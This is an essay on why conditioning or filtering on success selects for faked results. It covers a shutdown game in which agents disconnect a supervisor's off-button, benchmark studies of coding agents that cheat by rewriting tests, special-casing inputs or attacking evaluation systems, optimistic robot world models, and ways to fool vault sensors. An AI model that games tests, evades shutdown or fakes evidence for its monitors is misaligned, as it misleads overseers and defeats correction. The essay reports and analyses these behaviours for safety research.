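$$\text{new probability of } a = \text{old probability of } a \times \frac{Q(a)}{V}$$

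When an agent imitates its own successes, an action that succeeds twice as often as average becomes twice as likely. If all actions succeed about equally often, the agent hardly changes. In Russo's example, an agent picks at random between two slot machines that pay out 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time. Imitating its wins raises its success rate from 50 to 50.005 percent, only 1 percent of the improvement available from always choosing the better machine.

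Russo proves that this update is the best possible within a limit on how far the agent's behaviour may change, when improvement is measured by the old agent's chances of success. The limit strongly penalises shifting probability onto actions the old agent rarely took. Its size is set by how much the choice of action affects success. The theorem also guarantees that imitating success exactly never lowers the success rate.

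The gambling game only seems to contradict that, because its condition was a score of exactly 1, while the real objective was a high average. Russo attributes such failures to a gap between the success criterion and the objective. In another example, 99 slot machines have erratic payouts averaging 0.5, and one steady machine averages 0.9. Counting only fairly high payouts as success favours the steady machine. If the threshold is too high, the erratic machines produce most of the successes and the agent gets worse.

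A faked score creates the same kind of gap. In an invented example, an agent attempts a task honestly in 99 percent of runs and edits the score file in the other 1 percent. Honest attempts succeed 1 percent of the time, and the edit always produces a passing score. In 10,000 runs, the agent records 99 genuine successes and 100 faked ones. A new agent that imitates these 199 runs will edit the file about half the time. The recorded success rate rises from 2 to 51 percent, while the real success rate falls from 1 to 0.5 percent. Russo's guarantee still holds, but only for the recorded score.

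### The shutdown game

Some researchers see return conditioning as a safer alternative to maximising a score. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, a forum post, compares the two to two ways of making a picture of a cat. Maximising a classifier's confidence that an image shows a cat produces a mess of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator asked for a cat produces an ordinary cat, because it imitates real pictures. An agent that imitates high-scoring people should likewise behave like a person, and should rarely tamper with its score if people rarely did.

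In a thought experiment called the shutdown game, an agent plays a video game while a supervisor has a button that ends the run and sets the score to zero. The agent can disconnect the button without penalty. A maximiser always disconnects it if there is any chance that the supervisor will press it, while a return-conditioned agent disconnects it only as often as successful players did.

Suppose players in the training data disconnected the button in 1 game in 1,000, and otherwise played equally well whether or not they did. If the supervisor presses a connected button in 1 percent of games, a million games contain 1,000 in which the player disconnected it and about 989,000 in which the player left it alone and escaped shutdown. Conditioning on success leaves the rate of disconnection at about 0.1 percent.

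If the supervisor presses the button in 99.9 percent of games, only 999 of the players who left it connected escape. They are now about as common among the successes as the 1,000 players who disconnected it.

| How often the supervisor presses a connected button | Successful players who disconnected it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 99.99% | 91% |

A reader objected that the original example depended on the threat being rare. If the supervisor had a 1 percent chance of pressing the button at each step, fewer than 1 in 1,000 players would survive a 700-step game without disconnecting the button, and more than half of the successes would come from players who had disconnected it. The reader also expected people to ask for scores higher than any in the training data. If those scores are almost impossible to reach with the button connected, a model that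 generalises well should infer that the button has to be disconnected.

The reply was that a model can understand that an action helps and still not take it, because the prediction also depends on how common the action was. This is correct. In the table, conditioning is much safer than maximising when the supervisor presses the button in 90 percent of games or fewer. The advantage shrinks quickly as presses become more common, and is mostly gone once the chance of escaping shutdown with the button connected falls below the 1 in 1,000 chance that a player disconnects it. The odds formula for faked records applies here too, with disconnection in place of faking.

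Lowering the model's temperature, which makes its choices less random, would make its more common choice even more common. Halving the temperature squares the odds of disconnection, so the rate would fall from 9 to 1 percent if the supervisor presses the button in 99 percent of games, but rise from 91 to 99 percent if the supervisor presses it in 99.99 percent.

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* makes a broader case for conditioning. It argues that a maximiser with enough freedom will almost certainly find some strange way to satisfy a flawed objective, whereas a predictor that has learned a slightly wrong idea of "good" will usually do something slightly wrong. The post acknowledges that a predictor can still output dangerous plans, but argues that this is less likely to happen by accident. This is plausible when ordinary behaviour often meets the condition, but ordinary behaviour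 almost never meets the conditions in the bottom rows of the table.

### Retraining on the agent's own runs

An agent that only imitates people will not do much better than the best of them, so developers often let it act and then train it further on its own runs. Douglas and colleagues show why this further training improves performance. In one of their card games, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Choosing diamonds every time always wins, starting with hearts wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two-thirds of the winners started with hearts, because most players who started with diamonds later chose hearts and lost. A model conditioned on winning therefore starts with hearts two-thirds of the time, even though it would always win if it started with diamonds.

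If the model trains on its own winning games, its chance of starting with diamonds rises from a third to a half, then to two-thirds and four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal play in the limit.

The same process can erode the protection against tampering. In the shutdown game, each round of conditioning and retraining divides the odds that the agent leaves the button connected by the same factor. If the supervisor presses the button in 1 percent of games, the agent needs almost 700 rounds before it disconnects the button half the time. If the supervisor presses it in 99.9 percent of games, the agent disconnects it half the time after one round and 99.9 percent of the time after two.

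*Safety considerations for online generative modeling* acknowledges that reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend) could come to look normal to such an agent. It expresses hope that this will happen slowly enough for people to notice and give negative feedback, and suggests drawing perhaps half of the training data from the original human runs at every stage. That would help in the top rows of the table but not in the fourth. In that row, an even mixture of human and agent data would contain about 25 percent disconnection after one round, and conditioning on success would raise it to 99.7 percent.

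### Coding tasks with no honest solution

When honest success is impossible, every recorded success is fake, however rarely the agent cheats. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates this situation for coding agents by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the task descriptions. One task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. The correct answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The agent is told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by violating its instructions.

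Each task has a *one-off* version, in which one expected answer is wrong, and a *conflicting* version, in which two tests require different results for the same input. Of these tasks, 103 come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and 349 come from SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real software projects.

Some agents rewrote the tests. Others added a special case for the tested input, or counted a test's calls to the function and changed the answer on the second call. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5 created an object that was equal to any text it was compared with, so it matched two contradictory answers.

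On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off versions and 54 percent of the conflicting ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 percent of the conflicting versions, and OpenAI's o3 on 49 percent. Models cheated much less on the short problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 percent of the one-off versions.

Newer models still cheat, though some do so rarely. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models altered LiveCodeBench tasks. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 percent of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8 percent and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 percent. None of the models passed a conflicting version of a task, so all of Sonnet's cheating was on the one-off versions, where its rate was 43 percent.

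Small changes to the instructions can have large effects, as this comparison of cheating rates shows.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Conflicting, short problems | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Conflicting, real projects | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and call a human | GPT-5 | Conflicting, real projects | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
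| Option to stop and call a human | o3 | Conflicting, real projects | 49% | 12% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Adding "This session is recorded." | Sonnet 5.5 | One-off, short problems | 37% | 10% | Ghosh |
| Adding a rule against special cases for tests | Sonnet 5.5 | One-off, short problems | 37% | 2% | Ghosh |

The option to stop reduced cheating much less for Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the agents did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and prevented agents from editing them, though agents could still cheat by writing special cases for the tests. Zhong and colleagues also had other models look for cheating in the transcripts. These monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on the real projects, where an agent might justify a cheat as preserving compatibility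 with older software.

Whether an agent cheats can also depend on what it knows about which code is accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six models, on problems with one faulty test. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone. In a later experiment, 4 of 68 agents cheated when told nothing about acceptance, and 30 of 68 did when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

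The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, but with no clear trend by capability. One of the institute's tasks was accidentally unsolvable, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

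Real tasks are more often hard than impossible. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) finds that, on hard problems, leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. But difficulty can also hinder cheating. In ImpossibleBench, agents cheated more on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones, perhaps because even cheating requires some understanding of the code.

### Keeping only the runs that pass

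Developers often run an agent on many tasks, discard the runs that fail the tests, and train a model on the rest. This is conditioning by rejection, which Russo treats as the same operation as return conditioning.

The share of fakes among the runs a developer keeps depends on how many tasks are unsolvable. Suppose an agent honestly solves 80 percent of solvable tasks and passes 54 percent of unsolvable ones by cheating. If 50 of 1,000 tasks are unsolvable, the developer keeps 760 genuine successes and 27 fakes, so about 3 percent of the kept runs are fake. If 500 are unsolvable, the developer keeps 400 genuine successes and 270 fakes, and the share rises to about 40 percent. In that second case, reducing the cheating rate to 9 percent, as the option to stop did for GPT-5, would lower the share to about 10 percent.

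Repeated attempts increase the number of fakes. If an agent cheats in 3 percent of its attempts at an unsolvable task, and the attempts are independent, a developer who allows 100 attempts has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one passing program. As with the planner that searches predicted footage, the search continues until something satisfies the test.

Unlike a predictor, a filter doesn't have to infer anything about the world, because it selects from runs that have already happened. The fake share is the proportion of passing runs that cheated. A manipulator that doesn't exist can't raise that share, even if a predictor would assign it a high probability. The developer can also check the programs with new tests, whereas nobody can examine the patients in a predicted laboratory.

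A few fakes among the kept runs can have a large effect on a model trained on those runs. *SpecBench* (2026) cites the Countdown-Code experiment, in which cheating in 1 percent of the fine-tuning examples led to severe reward hacking during later reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards high scores.

Developers can reduce this risk by letting the agent see some tests and filtering on others. A special case written for a visible test will usually fail a hidden test that checks the same input against the correct answer. The filter will still keep programs with bugs that neither set of tests covers.

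## Video models that show robots succeeding

A developer can run a coding agent a thousand times and test every program it writes, but robots are slower, and a failed grasp can break something. Robotics researchers therefore often run attempts inside a *world model*, a predictor that generates the video a robot's cameras would record. The vault's predictor was an imaginary system of this kind. Real ones now exist, and in 2026 several research groups measured how often they show a robot succeeding when it would actually fail.

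### Asking for a prediction or for a success

A world model usually gets a picture of the starting scene and a list of planned movements, and predicts the video that follows. The movements often come from a *policy*, the program that controls the robot. Researchers can estimate how good a policy is by counting successes in the predicted videos. They can also use the videos to compare possible movements before the robot makes one, or train the policy on predicted attempts instead of real ones.

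Some models take a sentence as input instead of the robot's movements. Given a starting picture and the words "the robot puts the apple in the crate", they generate a video of this happening. Another program can then estimate from the video how the robot should move.

If a planned movement puts the apple in the crate one time in five, a perfect model given that movement should show success in one video out of five. If the model is instead asked for a video of the apple going into the crate, it should show success every time, however rarely the robot manages it. The success is then an observation conditional, meaning the model was told to assume it was observed, so the video is no evidence that the robot can do the task.

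### Staging, luck and skewed data

Suppose a predicted video shows a robot lifting a full milk carton by one corner, but the real robot drops the carton when it copies the movement. The model may have predicted a clip that somebody staged, edited or animated, perhaps with an empty carton. It may have predicted a real but lucky attempt, as a return-conditioned agent does when it copies a risky action that happened to succeed. Or it may have wrongly predicted that the grip would hold because nearly all the robot videos in its training data ended in success.

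Only the staged, edited or animated clip is a faked record in the original argument's sense. A more accurate model would still predict such clips. Misjudging the grip is an ordinary error that better data should reduce.

Luck and skewed data are harder to tell apart, because people who build robot datasets tend to leave out failed attempts. If a dataset contains only successes, a clip of a weak grip will be in it only if the grip held. A model that predicted the dataset perfectly would therefore show weak grips holding, even though they can fail on the real robot.

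### A milk carton that should have stayed put

In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of robot world models and general video generators. They took movements that complete a task, such as putting an apple in a crate, and altered them so that the robot should fail. One change halves the grip force partway through, and another opens the hand while the object is in the air. Models that work from joint commands got the altered commands, while those that work from text got a description, for example that the robot tries to lift the apple with only 0.1 newton of force.

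A vision-language model then compared seven late frames of each altered video with the same moments in the video for the original movements. If the object was in the same place in most of the seven comparisons, the altered video did not reflect the change in movements. The failure score below is the percentage of altered attempts whose videos reflected the change.

| Model | Normal tasks completed | Failure score |
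|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7 |
| The same model after training on a humanoid robot's demonstrations | 92% | 23.1 |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters, after the same training | 92% | 12.8 |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 87.2 |
| Wan 2.2 | 92% | 56.4 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 35.9 |

Training on successful demonstrations made the smaller DreamDojo much better at showing normal tasks and worse at showing failures. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model giving success such a high starting probability that it outweighs the evidence from the movements. As a made-up example, suppose 98 of 100 training clips that begin with a hand above an apple end in success, so the odds of success start at 49 to 1. If a weak grip raises the model's odds of failure only tenfold, the odds of success are still about 5 to 1.

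The scores are rough because they compare two predicted videos without checking that either shows success. A model that fails in both can count as optimistic, and one with unstable pictures can count as realistic. The human ratings are also inconsistent, with Wan 2.1's rate of optimism at 50 percent in one table and 3.4 percent in another. The paper warns that poor video quality may explain the low rate, but Wan 2.1 has the best quality of the three models compared in an appendix.

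One video illustrates the problem more clearly than the scores. Wan 2.2 was instructed to show a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton. In its video, the robot lifts the carton cleanly, and the carton keeps its proper shape throughout. The model disregarded the part of the instruction that said the lift fails. Neither staging nor luck explains this well, because a staged clip that matched the instruction would also show a failed lift.

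Yang and colleagues blame training videos that mostly show success. But they report that the Wan models had no robot training data, so the imbalance would have to be in ordinary web video. Wan 2.2 may instead be bad at following a sentence that ends in "failed".

### Checking which attempts really fail

MiraBench treats every altered movement as certain to fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same six kinds of change but carried out the movements, in simulation or on a real robot arm, before judging any prediction. In one group of simulated tasks, 1,196 of 1,680 altered attempts succeeded anyway. Even at the strongest setting, reaching too far caused only 8 failures in 56 attempts. Some predictions that MiraBench counts as optimistic may therefore have been correct, although the two studies used different robots and tasks.

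Xu and colleagues call a model *failure-insensitive* if it cannot distinguish successful movements from failing ones that start in the same scene. Their main tests used Cosmos Policy, which predicts video and also gives each attempt a value that should be higher if the attempt will succeed. They called a prediction optimistic if a failed attempt got a value above 0.5.

After ordinary fine-tuning, 80 percent of the failures scored above 0.5, but so did 69 percent of the successes. The model's AUROC for telling them apart was 0.495, which is no better than guessing.

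In their fix, CureWM, the researchers alter the movements from successful demonstrations by varying amounts, carry them out, and add both the failures and the attempts that still succeed to the training data. They don't change the model's design or its training objective. With 242 failures and 580 successes added, the AUROC rose to 0.743, and 30 percent of new failures scored above 0.5. In three further training runs, 38 to 43 percent did.

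The original data already included 300 failures among 2,000 attempts, so a shortage of failures is not the whole explanation. Xu and colleagues point out that if the data show only one movement for each starting scene, a model can fit every outcome from the scene alone, without having to learn what a different movement would do. This no longer works when the data include two attempts that start from the same scene and end differently.

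They tested this with two models whose data included the same 580 successes but different sets of 140 failures. The first model's failures came from a policy's own attempts, and the second's were altered demonstrations that failed. The average value of a success exceeded that of a failure by 0.014 in the first model and by 0.124 in the second. This supports the explanation, but the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. The mathematical argument shows that the shortcut fits the data, but it doesn't show that a trained network uses it.

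### Why less optimism can mean a worse model

A model can avoid optimism by predicting failure for everything. On another group of tasks, LIBERO-10, only 2.5 percent of failures scored above 0.5, both before and after the repair, but the model also rated about 99 percent of successes as failures.

Xu and colleagues deliberately produced the same effect by labelling every altered attempt as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. The model trained on these labels was less optimistic than CureWM on the training failures (10.3 percent against 16.9 percent), but it gave successful attempts an average value of only 0.147. CureWM had a milder version of this problem, as the share of successes it rated as failures rose from 31 to 38 percent.

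The predicted video improved less than the values. For one set of 231 failures, the researchers compared each predicted outcome with recordings of the success and the failure. The share that looked closer to the success fell from 56 percent to 45 percent.

The repair worked better on a real arm moving a cup, where the researchers used a different world model, Ctrl-World. When fine-tuned only on successes, Ctrl-World produced success-like video for 27 of 30 failing movements, compared with 10 of 30 after the repair. These counts come from an automatic measure that exaggerates the problem. For 15 of the failures, the measure counted 13 videos as successes before the repair and 6 after it, while human raters counted 8 and none.

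Improving a model's predictions of failure did not always improve the robot's performance. Cosmos Policy chooses a robot's movements as well as predicting their outcomes. In a simulated kitchen, adding altered grasps to its training data cut its success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17.

### How far the videos overstate success

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how false successes affect estimates of a policy's success rate. Four policies made 240 attempts at three two-handed tasks in a simulator, and 96 succeeded. The researchers gave the movements from each attempt to Ctrl-World and to their own model, DreamTrue. People then judged the predicted videos without knowing which model had made them.

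Ctrl-World showed success for 26 of the 144 failed attempts and DreamTrue for 12. Li and colleagues then compared the predicted and actual success rates for each of the 24 combinations of policy, task and visual setting. Ctrl-World was off by 12.92 percentage points on average, and DreamTrue by 7.08. Each rate comes from only ten attempts, so one misjudged video changes the predicted rate by ten points.

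Ctrl-World overestimated success rates most where success was rare. A line fitted to its results gives an estimate of about 9 percent when the actual success rate is zero, and almost no overestimate when the actual rate is 100 percent. This pattern is partly unavoidable, because a model cannot show false success for a policy that never fails.

Rarity has a larger effect on the value of a single predicted success. The table below applies the odds formula to the two models' error rates. Only the first row describes the actual experiment, and the others assume the error rates stay the same on harder tasks.

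| Attempts that really succeed | Predicted successes that are false, Ctrl-World | Predicted successes that are false, DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 24% | 12% |
| 10% | 65% | 46% |
| 1% | 95% | 90% |

DreamTrue halves the share of false successes in the first row, but nine out of ten of its predicted successes in the last row are still false. A robotics team looking for a movement that solves a very hard task would therefore gain little by switching to it.

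The two models differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show which difference made DreamTrue more accurate. Li and colleagues also compared DreamTrue with an earlier version. They changed where the robot's hand ended up, generated videos of the altered movements, and rewarded the model for avoiding visible defects, such as an object rising even though the hand missed it. In a test with 160 altered movements, the share of videos with implausible contact between robot and object fell from 48 percent to 6 percent.

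The reward came from a second model, which was trained on human labels and given only the video. It can penalise a carton that floats upward in plain view, but it may miss one that rises behind the robot's arm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reward interactions that look plausible but are physically wrong. The owner of the vault had the same problem with a model that rated footage. Heavier training against such a model could produce false successes that are harder to see.

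### Discounting clips that look unreliable

False successes do more damage when a policy trains inside the world model, because the policy can learn whichever movements cause them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, try to limit this by scoring how far each piece of video can be trusted. The policy proposes eight steps of movement, the world model generates eight frames, and a reward model judges progress on the task. Another model gives the frames a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. The policy then receives

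$$\text{adjusted reward} = (1 - \alpha H) \times \text{original reward}$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A clip with a hallucination score of 0.8 keeps 76 percent of its reward if α is 0.3, and 20 percent if α is 1.

To train the scoring model, the researchers had the world model predict video for movements a robot had already made, then compared the predictions with the real footage. In a test on 50 clips, 18 of which people had marked as hallucinated, the score had an AUROC of 0.94. A standard measure of image quality had an AUROC of 0.31, which is worse than guessing, so the better-looking clips were, if anything, more likely to be hallucinated.

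Training with the score improved the robot's performance modestly. Policies trained with it succeeded in 63.7 percent of simulated tasks on average, compared with 60.9 percent without it and 48.7 percent before any training in the world model. On a real robot, the policy trained with the score succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for a policy trained by an earlier method without the score and 27 for the original policy. The three-attempt difference between the two trained policies could easily be due to chance.

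The score measures disagreement with real footage, so it can miss a false success. A blurred but correct video of a dropped cup may score worse than a sharp video that wrongly shows the cup staying in the hand, if the rest of the sharp video is right. Even a high score only reduces the reward, so a false success can still receive a larger reward than an accurately shown failure.

### When a clip looks like an animation

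These experiments support the claim that predicted video overstates real success. They also suggest that training data is the main cause, since adding failed attempts or penalising impossible contact made the predictions more accurate. None of them tested whether a model had inferred that footage was staged or edited. That inference would be odd for a model trained mainly on a laboratory's own recordings, because hardly any of those clips are fake.

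Hubinger and colleagues include image and video models in their argument. Web video includes films, computer games, trick shots with the misses cut out, and robot demonstrations in which a person controls the robot from off screen. A good predictor asked for a video of a robot juggling five eggs should account for all of these sources. If the web contained two real clips of this and 98 animated ones, 98 percent of the predictor's videos should resemble the animations.

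A small violation of physics in the opening frames can have the same effect. Suppose one web clip in 1,000 is animated, a falling cup pauses in mid-air in one animation in ten, and a camera fault makes a cup appear to pause in one real clip in a million. In a million clips, about 100 animations and one real recording will show the pause. A predictor given those frames should assign a 99 percent probability to the clip being an animation, in which the cup may well land unbroken.

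A world model's own errors could lead it to infer that it is continuing an animation. HaWMPO's model generates eight frames at a time and uses the last four as part of the input for the next eight. If the hand passes through the carton in one of those four frames, the model has to continue a video that no real camera would record. MiraBench's raters saw objects clearly pass through each other in 7 percent of the best model's clips and in 55 to 70 percent of the clips from three others. A model that has learned from cartoons might continue such a frame as a cartoon, in which robots drop things only when the plot requires it. But small errors that build up from frame to frame would also make the video less realistic, so worsening video does not prove that the model inferred an animation.

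Several things weaken this argument when it is applied to robot videos. The starting picture usually comes from a real camera, which is strong evidence that the video is not animated. A user who supplies only the robot's movements has not asked for success. A video model may also copy how a clip looks without inferring where it came from, much as language models absorbed false claims from documents that carried clear warnings. The argument is strongest when someone asks a web-trained model to show a robot doing a task that robots can rarely do, then treats the video as a plan.

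### A test with marked clips

Researchers could test this by controlling which clips are fake. They might film a robot trying to push pegs into holes of four sizes, with 1,000 real attempts and ten computer-generated successes for each size. In the generated clips, the robot's shadow would lag two frames behind its arm, a small physical error unrelated to the task. They would then train a video model on all the clips, ask it for successful attempts with pegs of a new shape, and count how many of the model's videos had the lagging shadow.

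| Real success rate | Lagging shadows if the model infers the source | Lagging shadows if it ignores how rare success is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2% | 6% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 6% |

The last column is the share of successes in the training data that are generated clips. The robot could also copy the movements from the videos that had normal shadows. If it then failed more often than expected from the videos, the model had shown lucky attempts.

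A second test would leave success out of the request. The researchers would give the model the opening frames of a real attempt at the smallest hole, once unchanged and once with the shadow edited to lag. Every training clip with a lagging shadow ends in success, so a model that infers the source should show the peg going in far more often after the edit. To check that the model had not merely linked the shadow with success, they could add generated clips of failures to the training data, each with a lagging shadow and a visible caption marking it as an outtake. The model should still predict success when the shadow lags and there is no caption.

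Current video generators would be poorly suited to a simpler test that looked for strange physics in videos of rare feats. MiraBench's raters examined 90 clips of falling objects from the larger DreamDojo model and found that the object failed to speed up properly in 60 percent of them. Because ordinary falls go wrong that often, a strange-looking fall in a video of a rare feat would reveal little about what the model had inferred.

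## Adding records, dates, signatures and proofs

One video clip or one title page is easy to fake, so a user might condition the predictor on many more records. Hubinger and colleagues suggest this as a way to rule out fiction, and expect that "getting more cameras" should eventually solve that problem. Someone who wants a real alignment textbook could condition on seeing it online on several days, none of them April 1st, and on technical reviews, news coverage and digitally signed statements from researchers who agree that the solution is valid. Whether adding records works against faked success in general depends on whether the false records arise separately or together.

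### Separate errors and shared ones

Suppose real success has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 and always produces every record the user asks for. After a failure, each record still has a 1 in 10 chance of showing success, independently of the others. Each added record then multiplies the odds of real success by ten, so six records make the odds even.

Now suppose that 1 failure in 10,000 involves a *common-cause fake*, a single act or error that makes all the records wrong together. Ten newspapers might copy one reporter's mistake, or one author might invent a paper along with its reviews. With n records, the odds become

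$$\frac{\text{genuine}}{\text{faked}} \approx \frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-n} + 10^{-4}}$$

| Records that show success | Odds of genuine success, separate errors only | Odds with the common-cause fake added |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 10,100 |
| 4 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 200 |
| 6 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 101 |
| 8 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| 10 | 10,000 to 1 | 1 to 100 |

Out of 100 million attempts, about 100 really succeed and about 10,000 involve the common-cause fake. Both groups meet every condition the user adds, so the odds of a real success against a fake never rise above about 1 to 100.

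Adding records changes which fakes remain. With two records, only 1 percent of the fakes have a common cause, but with six, 99 percent do. The extra records rule out careless errors but leave forgeries and mistakes that everybody shared. Only a record that the common cause would often fail to produce can raise the limit.

### When agreement lowers confidence

The odds in the table level off because real success was certain to produce every record. In practice, real success can fail to produce some records, and further agreement among them can then make success less likely. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a police line-up.

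They take their error rates from an experiment in which witnesses picked out the culprit 52 percent of the time. They estimate that a witness picks an innocent suspect about 13 percent of the time. But suppose 1 line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased line-up, witnesses choose the suspect 90 percent of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

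If half of all suspects are guilty, one identification raises the probability of guilt to 79 percent and three raise it to 94 percent. Further unanimous identifications lower it, and after ten it is 59 percent. At a fair line-up, ten witnesses would all identify a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, while at a biased line-up all ten would identify the suspect about one time in three. Even if only 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are slightly weaker evidence than three.

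Some disagreement among witnesses can therefore strengthen the evidence. If 1 percent of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt in the same model is above 99 percent when seven out of ten witnesses choose the suspect. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict.

Conditioning on ten enthusiastic reviews of an alignment paper may select for fake reviews, because real papers attract objections and misreadings. A court has a similar reason to doubt ten witnesses who agree on everything. Adding a lukewarm review could make the set more believable, but a competent forger could add one too.

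### Dates, addresses and signatures

Hubinger and colleagues propose labelling every training document with its date and web address, so that a user can ask for a document from a particular site on a particular day. The developer would commit to using only genuine labels in training and make this as obvious to the model as possible. False labels in later prompts should then do no harm if the model has learned to predict only its training data. If it has learned to predict any similar stream of text, it can treat a false label as text the user typed rather than as evidence of the document's source and date.

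Labels and signatures could remove many of the fakes in the earlier invented count of papers with expert endorsements. That count had 430 fakes for every genuine solution: 200 works of fiction or parody, 100 prompts, 80 papers by overclaimers and 50 honest errors. If reliable labels removed all the fiction and the prompts, 130 fakes would remain. If the overclaimers had made up their endorsements, requiring valid signatures from the named experts might remove their papers too.

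The 50 honest errors would remain, because the experts who signed those papers believed them. That would leave 50 fakes and one genuine solution, so 98 percent would still be fake.

### Evidence the user cannot invent

The user also has to get the signatures. A signer computes a digital signature from a text and a secret number, and anyone can check it with a matching public number. A user who invents a researcher's endorsement doesn't have the researcher's secret number, so they can't produce a valid signature. The researcher could supply a real one, but an honest researcher would not endorse a paper that nobody has written.

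A signature is easy to check but hard to fake, like the factors of the 617-digit number RSA-2048. A strong predictor might notice that a supposed factorisation or signature is wrong and conclude that somebody made up the whole set of documents.

Hubinger and colleagues consider leaving such details out, so that the predictor has to fill in whatever is most plausible. They worry that the gaps would be a clue, since the missing details would be exactly the ones that are hard to fake.

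Ordinary documents can also show signs that the user invented them. Ten news reports made up by one person may stress the same points and mention nothing else that happened that week. An AI could write more varied reports, but the predictor might recognise its style and continue with what that AI would write. The user could instead condition on a second model's verdict, such as that an image contains a dog, without supplying the image. This avoids an inconsistent input, but an image that gets this verdict wrongly also meets the condition.

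The user is also a common cause of the documents. An eleventh supporting document makes the real event somewhat less likely, because real events do not always leave eleven documents, while someone writing a prompt can add another in a minute. If the predictor gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to a prompt containing the whole collection, the limit in the table applies even in a world without liars.

### More sensors in the vault

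The owner of the diamond vault can install real sensors instead of describing imaginary ones. Readers of the 2021 report proposed several ways to use them, and ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how each could fail.

One proposal is to keep a second camera in reserve. The planner chooses actions by the first camera's footage, so it has no incentive to fake the second's, and a mismatch between the two would reveal a screen in front of the first. People could also check the second camera before labelling examples for the reporter, the part of the system that answers questions about the diamond. But the reporter might then learn to predict both cameras and answer as a person who had seen both would. ARC points out that the reporter could find out about the second camera by noticing it or by studying the owner's past behavior.

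A trick can also fool the second camera by accident. A replica that a planner puts on the pedestal to fool one camera looks right from every angle. Suppose that out of 100 designs for the vault's AI, 90 would fool only the first camera, 5 would fool both and 5 would protect the diamond. The second camera exposes the 90, but half of the designs that pass still don't protect the diamond. If the owner adjusts the design after every failure, the adjustments may favour designs that fool both cameras.

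Another proposal trains the predictor to give any sensor's readings from a description of the sensor. The owner would place many sensors at random, record their readings, and later ask what a sensor in some other spot would show. Every sensor described during training existed, but a predictor that knows there is no sensor in the new spot may conclude only that somebody typed a description of one, as it might with an invented news report.

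The owner could instead ask a second AI for an experiment that would reveal tampering, such as building an x-ray machine to show that the room is empty. ARC objects that the experiment could itself fake evidence of tampering in an untouched room. Looking for the shortest revealing experiment doesn't solve this. Suppose that undoing 10N + 100 steps of tampering takes N steps. A deception that took 200 steps can be exposed in 10, but one that took 2,100 steps needs 200. That is long enough to fake the evidence from scratch, so the most thoroughly altered rooms could look the safest.

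People might also hope to recognise hidden tampering by its resemblance to blatant tampering. ARC imagines an AI that prevents this by installing a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any of those actions would then stop the tampering instead of making it visible.

In ARC's most extreme case, tiny machines replace everything in the room and imitate how the original objects would respond to any test. If somebody breaks a fake egg, the machines make a cracking sound and produce a yolk, so no sensor would reveal the replacement. ARC argues that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

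Against a less capable thief, a different kind of sensor can help more than many extra cameras. Suppose only 1 in 100 thieves who can fake every camera can also fake the reading of a scale under the pedestal. With the probabilities in the table, adding the scale would raise the limit from odds of 1:100 to about 1:1. A second scale might add almost nothing, since a thief who can fool one can probably fool both.

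### Answers that the user can check

A user can avoid much of this difficulty by asking for something they can check themselves. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program called the *kernel* checks whether each step follows from the rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

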